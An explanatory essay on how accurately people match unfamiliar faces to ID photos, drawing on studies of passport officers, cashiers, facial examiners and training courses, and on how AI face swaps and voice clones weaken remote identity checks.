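# How reliable human identity checks are once AI can forge faces and voices

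## What an identity check asks, and how its errors are counted

A passport officer makes an identity check by comparing a traveller with the photograph in a passport and deciding whether the passport belongs to that person. Bank clerks make the same kind of decision on video calls, as do help-desk workers when a caller gives an employee's name and asks for a new password. The checker usually has a credential, meaning stored evidence of what the rightful person looks or sounds like, such as a passport photo or a recorded voice sample. The face or voice is almost always unfamiliar, meaning that the checker has rarely or never encountered it before. Fysh and Bindemann (2022) point out in *Understanding face matching* that nobody identified strangers from photographs before photography became widely available in the twentieth century.

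In what feels like a single judgement, the officer has to settle three questions: whether this is the person in the picture, whether the picture is genuine, and whether someone is really there. At a desk, the answer to the third is so obvious that no officer stops to ask it, but it isn't obvious at all on a video call.

### Three ways to be an impostor

A borrowed passport fails an identity check on only one question, which is whether the person presenting it is the person in the photograph. DHS OIG's *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), includes the case of a man who presented his brother's valid US passport. HSToday, a trade outlet, reported a similar case from Toronto, where a Canadian traveller tried to enter the United States on her sister's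 passport. An expert in forged documents could examine passports like these and find nothing wrong, because a government issued them and the photographs show the rightful holders. A check that a living person is at the desk would also find nothing wrong.

Matching is the task of judging whether two images or recordings, seen or heard together, come from the same person. Border agencies treat impostors who carry legitimate documents as a separate problem from fraudulent documents. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens* (2025), the rule that extends photographing of foreign travellers at US borders, makes this distinction and includes among its aims verifying that the traveller is the "true bearer". Nobody knows how common such impostors are. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, a study of the passport officer's task, attributes this partly to poor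 records of arrivals at the UK border.

A thief can also lift the laminate of a stolen passport and insert a photograph of his own face. Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018), in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, contrast this method with using a similar-looking person's genuine passport. Careful matching makes things worse when the photograph has been replaced, because it does show the thief, and the officer becomes more certain of the match the longer the comparison lasts. Only inspecting the document would help.

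This second task is generally called authenticity judgement, which means deciding whether an image, video or recording captures a real person or whether somebody generated or altered it. For a passport, this includes checking the page around the picture, since a genuine photograph in the wrong passport is still a forgery.

A liveness check tests whether a real person is present at the camera or microphone at that moment. On a bank's video call, for example, a fraudster with a stolen licence might replace the camera picture with an old recording of the licence's owner. The licence and the footage are both genuine, and the face on the screen matches the licence, but the owner is somewhere else and doesn't know the call is taking place. Of the three checks, only the liveness check could catch this fraud.

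The division is less clear when AI alters the video. *Threats and Security Considerations*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a deepfake video (one in which AI gives a person another person's face) that impersonates the owner of a stolen driver's licence. Such a video fails on authenticity as well as on liveness. If the fraudster swaps the face live, there is a real person at the camera, though not the one shown on the screen, so a test that only looks for signs of life could pass the fraudster.

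NIST's rules for enrolling people in online services treat the three tasks separately. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) requires training and yearly assessment for staff who compare faces, including practice on relatives and twins. Staff who inspect documents need different training, on features such as microprinting and damaged lamination, and different tools, such as magnifiers and ultraviolet lamps. Video sessions also require technical controls to check that the picture comes from a real camera, and unpredictable requests to the applicant, such as moving an object between the face and the lens. Temoshok and colleagues state that comparing a captured face with a credential does not prevent the injection of forged video. An impostor can choose which of the three tasks to attack, so an officer's skill at comparing faces does not protect against a fraud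 in which the faces match.

### Two errors and a leaning

A checker can make two kinds of error, whichever question it is answering. A false acceptance passes an impostor or a forgery as genuine, and a false rejection refuses a genuine person or picture. The rates of these errors have different denominators. Temoshok and colleagues define the false acceptance rate for documents as the number of fraudulent documents a system accepted divided by the number of fraudulent documents it processed, so the number of genuine documents doesn't affect it. The false rejection rate, likewise, is calculated from genuine documents only.

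*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports how often Australian passport officers made mistakes when comparing live people with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos, so they caught 86% of impostors. They refused 6% of the valid photos.

Neither rate means much without the other, because an officer could get a false acceptance rate of zero by refusing everybody, or avoid refusing any genuine traveller by accepting everybody. One rate also can't be inferred from the other. When Fysh and Bindemann compared people's scores on match pairs (two images of one person) and mismatch pairs (images of two people), those who did well on one kind tended, if anything, to do slightly worse on the other.

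Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks that involve telling two kinds of case apart, splits performance into sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a checker separates impostors from genuine holders, regardless of which answer the checker leans towards. Response bias is the checker's tendency to answer "same person" or "different", which varies between officers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call the separation of the two the theory's major contribution to psychology.

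The idea behind the measurement runs as follows. Every traveller gives the officer some impression of mismatch, weak or strong. Genuine holders mostly give weak impressions and impostors mostly strong ones, but the two groups overlap, because people age and change their hair, and because some impostors look very like their victims. The officer sets a threshold somewhere along this scale and refuses anyone above it. An impostor above the threshold is a hit, and a genuine holder above it is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their standard deviation:

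d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A hit rate of 86% gives a z of 1.08, so the threshold is 1.08 standard deviations below the average impostor. A false alarm rate of 6% gives a z of −1.55, so the threshold is 1.55 standard deviations above the average genuine holder. Therefore d′ = 1.08 − (−1.55), or about 2.6.

A d′ of zero means that the checker cannot tell the groups apart. If the checker favours neither answer and impostors make up half of all cases, a d′ of 1 gives about 69% correct answers, 2 gives about 84%, and 3 gives about 93%. The d′ is the same whichever answer counts as the hit. Some researchers count "same person" for a genuine holder as the hit, which gives these officers 94% hits and 14% false alarms. Their threshold lies closer to the average impostor than to the average genuine holder, so they were somewhat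 more inclined to say "same person".

The figure of 2.6 should be read with a little caution. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is free of bias only if both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, which yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm. They also advise against pooling the answers of people who differ much in ability. The passport officers differed a great deal, so the figure is a fair summary of their overall performance but does not describe any particular officer well.

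Calculating d′ helps explain why an officer's performance has changed. Suppose an officer catches 86% of impostors in one week and 70% in a later week. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) warns that such a fall can come from lost sensitivity or a shifted threshold, and that the detection rate alone cannot show which. To tell them apart, we also need the share of genuine holders the officer refuses. If that share drops from 6% to 2% over the same period, d′ stays at about 2.6, and the officer has only become readier to say "same person". If it rises to 10%, d′ falls to 1.8, and the officer has become worse at telling people apart.

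### The same officers at a real desk

In the Australian test, about half of the photos were fraudulent, and the officers were wrong 10% of the time overall, an accuracy of 90%. The share of all cases that are impostors or forgeries is called prevalence. It is far below a half in real identity checks, so the same two error rates would produce a different mix of errors there.

If 100 of 100,000 travellers are impostors, the officers catch 86 of them and miss 14. They also refuse 6% of the 99,900 genuine travellers, which is 5,994 people. Of the 6,080 people they stop, only 86, or 1.4%, are impostors. The share is this low because there are so many genuine travellers that the 6% wrongly refused far outnumber the impostors caught, even though the officers are as accurate as before.

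Overall accuracy at this desk is 94%, higher than in the test, but an officer who passed everyone without looking would score 99.9%. Checkers who score 90% on a half-and-half test can perform quite differently at a desk, as the table shows. The first row uses the measured rates, and the other two describe invented checkers who would also score exactly 90% on the test.

| Checker | Impostors caught | Genuine holders refused | d′ | Impostors who pass (of 100) | Genuine travellers stopped (of 99,900) | Impostors among all those stopped |
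|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the test by White and colleagues | 86% | 6% | 2.6 | 14 | 5,994 | 1.4% |
| Equally sensitive, more suspicious | 94% | 14% | 2.6 | 6 | 13,986 | 0.7% |
| More sensitive, less suspicious | 81% | 1% | 3.2 | 19 | 999 | 7.5% |

The suspicious checker lets through the fewest impostors but stops fourteen times as many genuine travellers as the checker in the last row. Which checker an airport should choose depends on how much harm a missed impostor does compared with a delay, which accuracy figures don't measure.

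One impostor in 1,000 is probably too high an estimate for an airport. DHS OIG examined the records of 51.1 million travellers who entered the United States between May 2019 and September 2021 through airports where software compared their faces with stored photos. Officers sent about 23,000 of them to a second inspection because the faces did not match, and the agency identified 39 impostors, fewer than one per million travellers. The true number must be somewhat higher, since the auditors could not count impostors whom nobody flagged or whom the second inspection wrongly cleared. But for the rate to have been one in 1,000, some 51,000 impostors would have had to arrive and all but 39 go undetected. At one impostor per million, officers with the Australian error rates would stop about 70,000 people for each impostor they caught. The calculation also assumes that officers judge faces the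 same way when impostors are rare, which they may not.

A second look is part of the answer. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who disagreed over the same X-rays, partly because their biases differed. After learning this, the radiologists were told to read every image with a low threshold for suspicion, then reread the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Second inspection at an airport can work the same way, with the first officer using a low threshold if a refusal means only a few minutes' delay. However, second inspection does not catch the 14 impostors whom the first officer passed.

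### What AI changes

Impostors used to need a victim who looked like them or, on the telephone, to be able to mimic the victim's voice. White and colleagues note that people who use false photo-ID have an interest in choosing lookalikes or changing their own appearance to match. AI removes both needs. A fraudster can put the victim's face on a video call, or speak through a voice clone, which is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person. On the video call, the checker compares the victim's face with the victim's photograph and correctly finds that they match.

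The check therefore depends on authenticity and liveness. Temoshok and colleagues describe attackers who pair generative AI with injection, inserting forged media between the camera and the workstation of the person who checks it, and they consider every type of remote identity check vulnerable to this in some way. Security Magazine reported that NIST's revised standard for exchanging biometric data now classes synthetic and morphed face images (a morph blends two people's photos into one) as non-biometric content. A passport desk is less vulnerable than a video call because AI cannot change the face of someone standing at the counter, though it can still change the photograph that went into the passport.

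Cheap forgery may also raise the number of attempts. If impostors became ten times as common, 1,000 in every 100,000 people, the officers in the example would catch 860 and miss 140, and seven out of eight people they stopped would still be genuine. Even these figures assume that the officers would still catch 86% of impostors. They reached that rate with unaltered photographs of real people, and with impostors the researchers had picked from a small group of students.

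## Matching a stranger's face to a photo

Comparing a stranger with a genuine photograph is hard because pictures of one person can look very different and pictures of two people can look much the same. *Variability in photos of the same face* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2011) describes several sources of variation. The face moves from one millisecond to the next and ages over decades, and skin reflects light differently depending on circulation and general health. Lighting varies from place to place, and cameras differ in resolution and contrast. A checker who notices a difference between two pictures has to work out whether these factors could explain it or the pictures show different people.

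To test how well people recognize a stranger across different photos, Jenkins and colleagues gave 20 British students a shuffled set of 40 photos, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities. The students knew neither woman and were asked to make one pile for each person. They had no time limit, but nobody told them how many people to expect. The median number of piles was 7.5, the highest was 16, and none of the students made the correct two.

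The students rarely put the two women in the same pile (less than once each, on average), so nearly all their mistakes were the kind that would cause false rejections at a desk. This is partly because nobody had picked the two women for their resemblance, as an impostor would. Lookalikes lead to false acceptances instead. Fysh and Bindemann had 71 students judge 60 pairs of photographs and then rate how alike the faces in each pair were. Students made more mistakes when two different people seemed alike, and when two pictures of one person seemed different. Similarity correlated strongly with accuracy, at −0.79 for pairs showing different people and 0.73 and 0.88 for two sets of pairs showing the same person. Rating the pairs after judging them may have inflated these figures a little. Still, people seem to judge strangers' identity mostly by likeness, which is an unreliable guide.

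Faces are harder to match when the photographs were taken months apart. A passport can stay valid for ten years, but most laboratory tests use photographs taken on the same day. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* describes a 2013 experiment in which viewers recognised 90% of pairs showing the same person when both photographs were from the same day, but only 70% when they were taken several months apart. It reports a similar drop, from 91.2% to 76.7%, in its own experiments.

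Smaller changes also affect matching. *Face masks and fake masks* (Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which people were less accurate when one of the two faces had glasses. In *A grey area*, people were more likely to accept two different people as the same person when the photographs differed in colour, which is a problem for identity cards with greyscale pictures.

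Passport rules don't necessarily produce a good likeness either. Jenkins and colleagues had students rate 480 photographs of British celebrities on a seven-point scale of likeness. Photographs that met the UK passport rules on pose and expression scored 3.92 on average, and the others scored 4.23. The main reason was the ban on smiling. Celebrities smile in most of their published pictures, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary people.

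### What changes when the face is familiar

Dutch volunteers who knew both celebrities sorted the same cards into a median of two piles, and nearly all of them placed every card correctly. The photographs therefore contained enough information to identify the women, but the British students could not use it.

In *Redesigning photo-ID to improve unfamiliar face matching performance*, White, Burton and colleagues (2014) showed students in Glasgow and Sydney pairs of pictures of British and Australian celebrities, so that the faces familiar to one group were mostly unfamiliar to the other. Both groups were more accurate with the celebrities they knew, whether the two pictures showed the same person or different people. Because both groups saw the same pictures, the advantage can't have come from some faces being easier than others.

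Psychologists have several explanations for this advantage. One, used by Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016) in *Solving the Border Control Problem*, is a model that Bruce and Young proposed in 1986. After a brief encounter, a viewer stores something close to a particular picture of the face, called a pictorial code. Further encounters build a structural code, a description that holds across different views. A passport officer who has just met a traveller has only the pictorial code, so a change of angle, lighting or camera is enough to disrupt the comparison.

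One theory is that the mind forms its lasting description of a face by averaging the images it has seen, so that shadows and passing expressions cancel out and the constant features remain. Jenkins and colleagues put more weight on the range of appearances, and think that knowing a face means knowing how that particular face varies. Someone who has learned how a sister's face changes with tiredness or a new haircut has learned little about how a stranger's face changes. If they are right, this would help explain why a lifetime of recognising friends doesn't prepare people to match strangers to their passport photos.

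These theories suggest putting more than one picture on the card. In the experiments on redesigned photo-ID, viewers recognised more match pairs when they compared a photograph with an average of several pictures, or with up to four separate pictures, than with a single one. Four separate pictures helped more than an average when the face was unfamiliar, which fits the idea that the range matters. But in two live experiments with 1,999 participants in total, neither alternative counted as an improvement. People were right 79.9% of the time with one photograph, 82.4% with four and 76.9% with an average. Seeing a few pictures of someone probably helps much less than knowing them.

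Fysh and Bindemann suggest that viewers comparing unfamiliar faces decide "same" by adding up similarities across the whole face, and "different" by weighing a few telling differences against many similarities. Two strangers may well have similar noses, so a similar nose is weak evidence that two pictures show one person, while very different noses are much stronger evidence that they show two. This theory would explain why the people who are good at accepting genuine pairs are often not the ones who are good at spotting impostors. It would also explain why familiarity removes the split between accepting matches and rejecting mismatches. Once viewers have learned a set of faces, the faces they find easiest to accept are also the easiest to tell from someone else's.

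### The Sydney passport office

The Australian officers who accepted 14% of fraudulent photos and refused 6% of valid ones worked at the Sydney Passport Office, where White and colleagues tested them during normal working hours. The three tests involved 49 officers, who had been in the job for more than eight years on average. All but three had completed a short course in comparing faces.

In the live test, 34 students played applicants. Each handed an officer a card with a code number. The officer typed the code into a laptop, which displayed a photo for ten seconds, either of the applicant or of the student who looked most like the applicant. The applicants couldn't see the screen and didn't know whether the photo was theirs, so they had no reason to look nervous when it wasn't. Each of the 30 officers made about 27 decisions.

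White and colleagues consider parts of this task much easier than real work. The photographs were only a few days old and came from a high-quality camera. The researchers also had to choose each impostor from 17 students of the applicant's sex, who looked very different from one another, so even the best match was often not very close. But the photograph was small and disappeared after ten seconds, which may have made the task harder for the officers. On balance, 14% is probably a low estimate of how often a well-chosen impostor would get through.

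Two years later, the researchers ran another test using older pictures. Of the original 34 students, 21 supplied a new photograph from a phone or webcam and a scan of their current licence or passport. Then 27 officers and 38 university students compared each new photograph with either the official picture or the one from two years before. They judged 84 pairs each, with no time limit.

The officers and students together recognised only 70.9% of pairs showing the same person, and correctly rejected 89.4% of pairs showing different people. The officers took much longer to decide than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall. They had a small advantage in one condition, matching a new photograph to official ID of the same person, where the students did particularly badly.

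These rates give a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 2.6 in the live test. The bias was also reversed, with both groups more inclined to say "different". White and colleagues suggest that as a photograph ages, it looks less like its owner but no more like anyone else.

No passport desk could operate while refusing 29% of genuine holders. If checkers with a d′ of 1.8 became trusting enough to refuse only 1%, they would catch about 30% of impostors. This calculation is rough and subject to the same cautions as the d′ for the live test, but it gives some idea of how much an old photograph weakens the check, even when checkers refuse few genuine travellers.

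Thirty officers also took the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which consists of 40 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs show the same person, photographed a few minutes apart with different cameras. The officers saw each pair for six seconds on a large screen and scored 79.2% on average. The norm, from 194 members of the general population, is 81.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Officers who did well on the test also tended to catch more impostors at their desks, with a rank correlation of 0.43, so the test measures part of the skill they use at work. Scores didn't predict how often officers accepted genuine applicants, probably because nearly all of them were good at that.

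### Cashiers, and a harder test

Kemp, Towell and Pike (1997) found far larger errors in a supermarket. According to Times Higher Education, 44 undergraduates went shopping with credit cards that bore genuine signatures and a photograph. The photograph was either a recent picture of the shopper, a picture of the shopper with a changed appearance, or a picture of someone else, who either did or did not resemble the shopper. Bobak and colleagues report that cashiers accepted 64% of the cards showing a similar-looking person and 34% of those showing someone who looked nothing like the shopper. The cashiers were experienced and knew that a study was going on.

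The 34% figure is hard to explain by the difficulty of matching alone. Some cashiers may have barely glanced at the card or been reluctant to accuse a customer. The supermarket study therefore probably measures willingness to challenge people as well as the ability to compare faces, and both matter to a shop. The result is less relevant to passport officers, whose job is to challenge people.

Low motivation is a less convincing explanation for poor scores in the laboratory. Bobak and colleagues gave the long version of the Glasgow test to two groups of ordinary people and offered one group an extra £1 for every ten percentage points above chance. The group offered the bonus was no better at telling faces apart, but it was more inclined to say "same person". On a harder test, the difference in accuracy between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The bonus was small, so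 a larger one might have had more effect.

The Glasgow test is fairly easy, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge, although fewer than 5% of people get every answer right. The Kent Face Matching Test is closer to a real check because it pairs a good portrait with a small photograph from a student card, in which the lighting, pose and expression vary. Ritchie and colleagues put the average score across three studies at 66.2%, when guessing would give 50%. No single figure therefore describes how well people match faces. An organisation that tests its staff on clean photographs from the same day will get much higher scores than one that uses pictures like those on its customers' cards.

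### Faces of another ethnicity

People generally remember faces of their own ethnicity better than faces of other ethnicities. Megreya, White and Burton (2011) tested whether the problem lies only in memory by asking British and Egyptian viewers to match faces while all the pictures remained in view. Both groups were still less accurate with faces of the other ethnicity. At least part of the difficulty must therefore arise when people look at the faces, so it also affects a passport officer with the photograph in hand.

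Kokje, Bindemann and Megreya (2018) found the same disadvantage in Arab and white viewers. People who were good at matching faces of their own ethnicity also tended to be good at matching faces of the other, which suggests that they use the same ability for both, but less effectively for the other ethnicity.

Much of the research in this area uses only one picture of each person, or two that differ only in expression, viewpoint or camera. Researchers have therefore learned more about how people confuse two faces than about how they fail to recognise one person in varied pictures. This gap matters because an officer who fails to match a traveller of a different ethnicity to their own photo will wrongly refuse them.

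The faces Fysh and Bindemann took from the Kent test were all white. An officer at an international airport sees a much wider range of faces, so average scores from tests like this one may well overestimate accuracy in that job.

### Does expertise make a face check safe?

A common defence of photo-ID is that people are experts with faces, so a face check is safe. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs several premises:

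1. People recognise faces extremely well.
2. Checking a stranger against a photograph uses the same ability.
3. People who were bad at it would notice and correct themselves.
4. Performance at this level is good enough to rely on.

People recognise faces they know extremely well, as the Dutch volunteers demonstrated, but they do not recognise strangers' faces as well. The British students had the same cards and presumably just as much experience of faces in general, but they did not know these two faces.

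Researchers disagree about whether people are experts with unfamiliar faces. Young and Burton (2018), in *Are we face experts*, accept this only in the limited sense that experience influences how people perceive them. Rossion (2018) replied that people do have visual expertise with unfamiliar faces, and that researchers must understand it before they can explain what familiarity adds. Sunday and Gauthier (2018), in *Face Expertise for Unfamiliar Faces*, also rejected the idea that people are experts only with faces they know.

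This objection has some merit. In an experiment with human and monkey faces, people were better at telling two human strangers apart than two monkeys, so they have some skill with unfamiliar human faces. But they were no better at recognising that two pictures showed the same human than that two pictures showed the same monkey. A person can be better with human faces than with any other kind of object and still accept one false passport photo in seven. The dispute is largely about what should count as expertise, and settling it either way would not change the error rates in Sydney.

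People rarely find out about their mistakes in recognising strangers. If you meet a stranger twice and don't realise it, you assume that you have met two people. White and colleagues make the same point about passport officers, who seldom learn whether a decision was right. Officers also recognise colleagues and relatives without effort every day, which may lead them to overestimate how well they recognise strangers.

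How accurate a face check must be depends on what it protects. A shop that sells alcohol can tolerate a higher miss rate than a border agency can. So even someone who accepts the other premises needs to know the error rates before calling the check safe.

### Does it help to meet the person?

Researchers have run several face-matching tests with live people, and the results fall in much the same range as those with photographs. These tests address the possible objection that photographs leave out most of what happens at a desk, where a person moves, talks and hands over a document.

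| Test | What people compared | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket cashiers (Kemp, Towell and Pike) | Shopper and photo on a credit card | 67.4% |
| Live experiments with 1,999 people | Live person and one photo | 79.9% |
| Megreya and Burton (2008) | Live person and a recent, high-quality photo | 83.1% |
| Campus test in *Face morphing attacks* | Live person and a photo 3–5 weeks old | 83.6% |
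| Sydney officers, live test | Applicant and a photo a few days old | 90% |
| Sydney officers and students, photo test | New photo and an older or official photo | 80% |
| Glasgow test, general population | Two photos taken minutes apart | 81.3% |
| Kent test, three studies | Portrait and student-card photo | 66.2% |

The campus test in *Face morphing attacks* is especially informative because each participant made only one decision, much as a bartender or receptionist would. Student volunteers approached strangers at a UK university, stood at a conversational distance, held up a small printed photograph and asked whether it showed the volunteer. The strangers could look for as long as they liked. They accepted 83.2% of genuine photographs and rejected 84.0% of photographs of somebody else, with 470 people judging each kind. About one person in six got it wrong, even though the odd question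 might well have made them more suspicious than usual.

Seeing a face move doesn't seem to make a stranger easy to identify. White, Burton and colleagues describe a test from 2009 in which viewers compared a live person with high-quality video from a week earlier. They made errors on 26% of match trials and more than 40% of mismatch trials. The tests with still photographs used different people and different faces, so these figures don't prove that video is worse.

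The document itself may make checks less accurate. Fysh and Bindemann cite evidence that people are worse at rejecting mismatched pairs when one of the two faces appears in a passport-style frame, while accuracy on matching pairs doesn't fall in the same way. The official-looking frame apparently makes people readier to accept a face. A passport's security features also don't help when someone uses a genuine passport borrowed from another person.

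Conversation is the strongest part of the reply, because the live tests hardly covered it. In Sydney the applicants didn't know when they were presenting a false card, so they had no reason to act guilty, and the officers were there to judge the photograph, not to interview anyone. A real officer can ask where a traveller has been or why the trip is so short. Such questions may well catch impostors whose faces pass, but they test knowledge and behaviour rather than the match between face and photo. The result also depends on what the officer asks, since anyone holding a stolen passport can memorise the name and date of birth printed inside it.

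## Experience, training and natural ability

An expert can be someone who has done a job for years, has been trained in it or has a natural gift for it, and the evidence on matching real faces is very different for each. Most people would call the passport officers in Sydney experts because they had both long service and training. A border agency knows how long its officers have served and which courses they have attended, but it may not know how good they are at matching faces.

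### Years on the job

*Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* (White, Towler and Kemp, 2021) reviewed 29 published tests that compared professionals with novices. Twelve showed no significant difference. Two groups consistently did better than novices: facial examiners, forensic specialists in comparing faces feature by feature, and police super-recognisers, who score far above average on face recognition tests without special training.

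Twelve out of 29 is less than half, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two groups are equally good. However, examiners receive long training and super-recognisers are identified by their high scores, so their results can't show that ordinary work with faces makes people better at matching them.

Comparing colleagues in the same workplace is a more direct test of experience. Among 27 of the Sydney officers, White and colleagues found no significant link between years of service and accuracy (the correlation was −0.24, so if anything the longer-serving officers did worse). *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports a similar result at the Australian Passport Office, where staff check faces that software has selected as possible matches for a passport applicant. The correlation with years of service was −0.25 for 24 reviewers and zero for seven facial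 examiners, and neither was significant. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit of experience. But individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and length of service explains little of that variation.

Wirth and Carbon (2017), in *An easy game for frauds?*, tested German Federal Police officers, who check passports at airports. The officers did better than novices, but Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super-recognizers*, cite the study as one in which professionals did no better than students, so that advantage is uncertain. Longer-serving officers tended to be less accurate, so experience is unlikely to explain any advantage over novices. This doesn't prove that the work harms ability, since they were also older.

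People improve with experience in many other fields. The Psychonomic Society's *When experience does not lead to expertise* gives the examples of football refereeing and wine, and suggests that ID checkers get plenty of practice without ever being taught a particular skill. Officers also get little feedback, which probably matters too. They may hear about genuine travellers they stopped by mistake, because a colleague clears them at the second inspection, but not about impostors they let through. This feedback could well teach officers to stop fewer people without helping them see faces any better.

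### Professional courses

Agencies usually respond to face-matching errors by sending staff on a training course, and many treat attendance as proof of competence. When they wrote *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) knew of only one earlier published evaluation of such a course, from the 1970s. In that study, police officers with three days of training did no better than people without it.

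Towler and colleagues first reviewed the materials from eleven face-comparison courses. Police, passport, border and intelligence agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US ran nine of them, and a private biometrics company ran the other two. Most courses took a single day. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Many also taught trainees to classify features, for example by labelling a face round, square or diamond-shaped. Fewer than half mentioned that matching strangers' faces is difficult, and only one cited research to support what it taught.

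The researchers then tested four of the courses on 152 novices and 236 practitioners, including control groups. Everyone matched pairs of faces before and after training. The control groups took courses that could not plausibly help, such as one on workplace safety, so any gain from repeating the test would appear in both the trained and control groups.

Two of the courses were online and took an hour. Sixty students took one or the other and did not improve on any of three matching tests. The third course was a half-day class for staff who check high-quality portraits such as passport photos. The 204 trainees worked for an Australian government agency and had been comparing faces for seven years on average, and they did not improve on any of the three tests either. About half of them had taken similar training before, which might have left less room for improvement, but the result was the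 same when the researchers excluded them.

These results are evidence that the courses did not help, not just a failure to find an effect. For the half-day course, the data were 5 to 14 times more likely if the course did nothing than if it helped. For the online courses, they were 33 to 111 times more likely.

Even so, 93% of the half-day trainees believed that their accuracy had improved, compared with 31% of the control group. An agency that evaluated the course by asking trainees would conclude that it worked very well. The course may even do some harm if it makes officers more confident but no more accurate.

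The fourth course lasted three days and introduced 32 British police officers and civilian staff to the method that facial examiners use. It was the only course with a measurable benefit. The trainees improved on a version of the Glasgow test, reaching 93%, but not on pairs like those in their casework, which combined a good portrait with a poorer image, such as a security camera still. They scored 72% on these pairs after the course, and students who had not taken it scored 71%.

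Towler and colleagues suggest that the poorer images lacked the fine detail the method depends on. Conditions at a passport desk are somewhere between those of the two tests, because the pictures are sharp but often years old. This makes it hard to say how much a three-day course would help there.

### Ears and facial marks

One way to design better training is to find out what experts look at and tell novices to look at the same thing. In 1987, Biederman and Shiffrar did this for the sexing of day-old chicks. They interviewed an expert who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and learned that he relied on a single feature, whether a tiny bead on the chick's genitals was convex or concave. One minute of instruction improved novices' accuracy by nearly 40%, making them as accurate as five professionals with decades of experience.

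In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) tried this with faces. They started from a 2017 experiment in which facial examiners rated how alike 11 features were in pairs of photographs. The examiners' ratings of the ears and of facial marks, such as freckles, moles and scars, best predicted whether a pair showed the same person. Novices thought the eyes and the shape of the face were more useful.

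The researchers put this into a short set of slides that told people to concentrate on ears and facial marks instead of looking at the face as a whole. Another set gave the same general advice but recommended the mouth and face shape, the two features that had been least informative for examiners. A control group read about resolving conflicts.

In the larger of two experiments, 121 people took one of the three courses online, in a median time of about five and a half minutes. Those who learned about ears and marks improved from 81% to 86% on the Glasgow test, while those who learned about the mouth and face shape fell from 81% to 74%. The control group's change, from 79% to 76%, was not significant. Towler and colleagues report the improvement as 6%, which is relative to the starting score. In the 2017 experiment, examiners scored 11 points higher than novices (89% to 78%), so a few minutes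 of instruction produced a gain nearly half as large as the examiners' advantage.

The failure of the mouth and face-shape course helps explain why the professional courses didn't work. Both sets of slides taught people to break the face into parts, as the professional courses do, but only one named parts worth comparing. Towler and colleagues think professional courses may fail because they don't teach trainees which features to prioritise. A trainee who gives every feature equal attention will give much of it to features that don't help.

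The benefit was limited to pairs of photographs that showed different people. People became better at detecting these mismatches, rather than just more inclined to answer "different". A border agency would want this improvement because impostors present mismatched pairs. The result also fits the idea that viewers reject a pair because of a few telling differences.

The training helped less when one of the images was of poor quality. People still became better at rejecting mismatches, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a real identity check, hair or a headscarf may also cover the ears.

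Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, tested the same training slides on pairs of faces in which one wore a surgical-style mask. The 46 people who took the training improved from 72.2% to 75.8%, while 44 controls stayed at about 72%. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the trained group's advantage over the controls fell just short of significance on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The advantage was significant on two secondary measures, overall accuracy and d′. The trained group also slowed down, from about 4.5 to 5.7 seconds per pair, which matters where there is a queue.

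The evidence about ears is mixed. When Megreya and Bindemann told people in one sentence which feature to look at, looking at eyebrows improved their performance and looking at ears worsened it. Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce those results with different photographs. The most useful features may therefore depend partly on the pictures, and agencies would benefit from testing the training on the documents their officers see.

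Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts, because people in these experiments took the second test soon after the slides. None of the experiments recruited passport officers. The course is short enough that an agency could repeat it every week if the effect faded within a month, but it would be of little use if the effect faded within an hour. Training people to spot morphs is a separate problem, as is training them to spot generated faces, which *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* examines.

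### How facial examiners work

Examiners work slowly, and their advantage depends on having time. *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (Phillips, White and colleagues, 2015) found that examiners were furthest ahead of students when both groups had longer to look. Turning the faces upside down also reduced the examiners' accuracy less than the students'. An upside-down face is hard to take in as a whole, but viewers can still compare its ears and moles, so this result suggests that examiners rely more on individual features than students do.

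*Can face identification ability be trained?* (Towler, Kemp and White, 2021) argues that people can match faces well in two ways. The first is by quickly perceiving the whole face, which is how people recognise friends and which training seems unable to improve. The second is by slowly comparing features, which people can learn to do.

The method suits jobs that allow time for each comparison. Examiners did no better than students when they had two seconds per pair, and did better only when they had up to 30 seconds. A forensic examiner preparing evidence for a court has much longer than that, but an officer with a queue of passengers does not. An agency would therefore get more out of examiners by sending them disputed cases than by putting them at the front desk.

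It is less clear how examiners become so good. Their training is more rigorous than the three-day police course, and senior colleagues mentor them and tell them when they are wrong. Some experimental evidence supports mentoring. Dowsett and Burton found that people who were poor at matching faces became more accurate after working through pairs of faces with someone better at it. But examiners may also have started with more talent, or chosen the job because they were good at it.

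To settle this, researchers would have to test examiners when they are hired and again over the following years. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) point to such a study of fingerprint examiners. The examiners improved with training and experience, and their ability before training predicted how accurate they later became. Dunn and colleagues knew of no such study for faces.

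### Super-recognisers

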